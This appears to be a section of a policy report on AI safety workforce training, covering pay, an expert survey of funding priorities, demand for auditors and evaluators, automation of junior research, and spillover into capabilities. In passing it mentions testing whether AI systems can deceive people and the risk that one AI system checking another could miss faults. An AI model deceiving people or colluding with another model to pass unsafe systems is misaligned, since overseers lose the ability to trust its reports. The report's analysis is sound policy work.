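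### Pay in other AI work

Frontier companies can pay some employees millions of dollars to speed up AI development, and 80,000 Hours believes that safety organisations can't compete with such offers. That is true for the most sought-after people. For the rest, the pay gap is large, but donors may be able to cover it. Giving 600 researchers an extra $200,000 a year each would cost $120 million a year. If donors have tens of billions to spend, they could pay for this for decades.

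It is less clear that donors should raise pay. Many safety researchers already accept lower salaries and would do the same work without a raise. The companies could also increase their own offers, and then the donors' money would mostly just raise researchers' incomes. Higher pay would do the most good if it went only to people likely to leave, especially mentors, because when a mentor leaves, the field also loses the people she would have taught. But employers can't easily tell who is about to leave, and staff soon learn that they can get a raise by threatening to.

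Pay matters less at the start of a career. Some jobs attract hundreds of applicants, so low salaries are evidently not keeping beginners away. Training more beginners does little to help an organisation that loses its experienced staff to better-paid work.

### What the expert survey found

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked researchers which areas of AI reliability and security most deserved funding. They invited 515 people and 53 replied. Respondents were given a list of 105 areas and rated the ones they knew on how much solving each would reduce the risk of severe harm and whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress.

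Of the 53 respondents, 52 rated at least one area highly on both questions. This suggests that more funding can still produce progress, which would be hard to believe if there were nobody left to hire. But each respondent judged one area at a time, and a project with $10 million can hire people away from another. At $400,000 a year for each researcher, $10 million would pay for about 12 people for two years. Funding all 105 areas at that level would require about 1,300 researchers, twice as many as the 2025 count found.

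O'Brien and colleagues list a shortage of skilled researchers as one of three obstacles to progress, along with too little money and uncertainty about what to study. They call for "targeted talent programs" and for subsidised access to frontier models, for example through the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, an American scheme that provides researchers with computing. These proposals are their own, as the survey's respondents rated subjects for research and did not compare scholarships with grants or larger computing budgets.

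Their ratings do bear on what kind of training would be useful. Eight areas scored highly for importance, but respondents doubted that $10 million over two years would achieve much in them. These areas include securing models against theft and understanding how a model reasons internally. O'Brien and colleagues think they probably need larger programmes lasting several years. Someone who joins such a programme could use a doctorate's worth of training and would have time to finish it. The ratings are only a rough guide, though, because three or four people at most rated several of the highest-scoring areas.

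### New demand for evaluators and auditors

Six of the ten highest-scoring areas in the survey involve better tests of what AI systems can do, including whether they can deceive people or help someone build a biological weapon. The 2025 count lists only three organisations under evaluation, AISI, METR and Apollo Research, with 100 people in all.

Demand for these skills is likely to grow. Illinois will require audits from 2028, and in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to having outside evaluators work inside the companies. The standards body that the largest developers are planning would certify auditors. If five companies each took ten full-time outside evaluators, they would need 50 people, half as many as the three specialist organisations had in 2025.

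An audit requirement creates jobs as well as a need for training. Audit firms would have a reason to hire beginners because they would be sure of having customers. They would then face the poaching externality, because a beginner who has learned to test one company's models can test any other company's, or join the company she has been auditing.

Not every auditor needs to be a researcher. Checking whether a company ran the tests it promised and kept proper records is closer to what INPO's evaluators do at nuclear plants than to research, and a good engineer could probably learn to do it in months. Judging whether the tests could have detected a dangerous model is much harder. If audit firms hire only people who can check compliance and records, a company could run poor tests, document them carefully, and still pass its audit.

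### Will AI do the work before students finish?

Organisations interviewed by MATS Research expected that within two to five years they would need fewer junior staff to carry out experiments, because AI systems would do more of that work. Counting from late 2025, that period runs from late 2027 to late 2030. Someone who starts a three-month fellowship in January 2027 will finish before it begins, while someone who starts a four-year doctorate in October 2027 will finish in 2031, after it has ended.

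That seems to favour short fellowships, but the organisations expected some skills to become more valuable, such as choosing promising questions, judging results and directing AI systems. Most of the technical organisations also thought that within two years they would place more value on people who can start new lines of research. A fellow who spends three months on a mentor's project mainly learns to carry out experiments, while a doctorate gives a student more time to learn the skills that employers expect to keep needing.

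These are predictions by people who hire researchers, and such predictions are often wrong. When a reader asked how well an earlier report from 2024 had held up, MATS Research had not formally checked. Closing a doctoral programme because of these predictions would be risky, but it would be equally risky to design one that spends four years teaching students to write code that an AI system can write quickly.

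People who think training will remain necessary can point to how engineers already use AI tools. According to MATS Research, senior engineers get more out of these tools than junior engineers because they notice when the code is badly designed. Junior engineers often accept such code, which someone later has to rewrite. In safety research, a mistake may be harder to notice. If an AI system wrongly concludes that a model is safe, nothing may appear broken, and the company may release the model.

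The number of people needed to check research results depends on whether AI speeds up checking as much as it speeds up research. Suppose researchers produce 1,000 results a year and one trained person can check 50, so checking everything takes 20 people. If AI raises output to 10,000 results and checking is no faster, the field needs 200 people. If AI also makes each checker ten times as fast, it still needs only 20. But people might reasonably hesitate to rely on one AI system to check another, especially if both came from the same company and could share the same faults.

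Automation could also make beginners more expensive to train. As with German apprentices, a trainee's work pays for part of her training. Suppose a junior researcher costs $150,000 a year, including her supervisor's time, and does routine experiments worth $100,000, so that training her costs her employer a net $50,000. If an AI system can do those experiments for $10,000, her work is worth only $10,000, and the net cost rises to $140,000. She may also learn less if she no longer runs experiments herself. Employers would then have even less reason to hire beginners, although they would still need experienced researchers, who must first be trained. This is a better argument for public funding than the current number of applicants, provided that the field still needs human judgment by the time the trainees have acquired it.

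### Does safety training speed up AI development?

80,000 Hours acknowledges that some people think the AI safety field has done more harm than good so far, for instance by drawing attention to how profitable AI could be. A more direct objection to training safety researchers is that they learn to train and modify large models, and can use those skills to make the models more capable.

Research done for safety can have the same effect. Researchers concerned with safety helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind those people prefer. The method made models more likely to do what users wanted, but it also made chatbots much better products, which brought more money into AI development.

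There is little evidence on what safety trainees go on to do. By MATS's own figures, between a fifth and a quarter of its earlier participants do work outside AI safety, and some may be developing more capable models. Job titles can also be misleading. The engineers described by MATS Research have to make a model safer without making it less useful, so the same person may do both safety and capabilities work on the same day. Counting people who move from safety teams to product teams would miss this overlap.

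Supporters of training can answer that the AI industry is far larger than the safety field. Suppose 1,000 people work on safety and 20,000 on making AI more capable, and a programme trains another 100 people in safety.

| Where the 100 trainees go | Growth in safety staff | Growth in other AI staff |
|---|---|---|
| 75 to safety, 25 to other AI work | 7.5% | 0.125% |
| 25 to safety, 75 to other AI work | 2.5% | 0.375% |

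Even if most of the trainees leave for industry, the safety field grows proportionally faster than the industry does. Companies can also recruit from a huge number of programmers, so a trainee who joins a product team may take a job that an equally good candidate would have filled, and so add almost nothing to the speed of development.

This answer works less well for exceptional people, whom training programmes try hard to select. 80,000 Hours argues that recruiting one of the best researchers is very valuable because they achieve far more than the average. By the same argument, losing one to a team that builds more capable models could do far more harm than the table implies, and the company might have had nobody comparable to hire instead.

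Funders can reduce the risk by choosing what to teach. An AI company's product teams have less use for a specialist in auditing than for a specialist in reinforcement learning or in making training run faster. Auditing skills can still help a developer find and fix a model's weaknesses. And if safety programmes avoided every skill developers want, their graduates would not understand frontier models well enough to find what is wrong with them.
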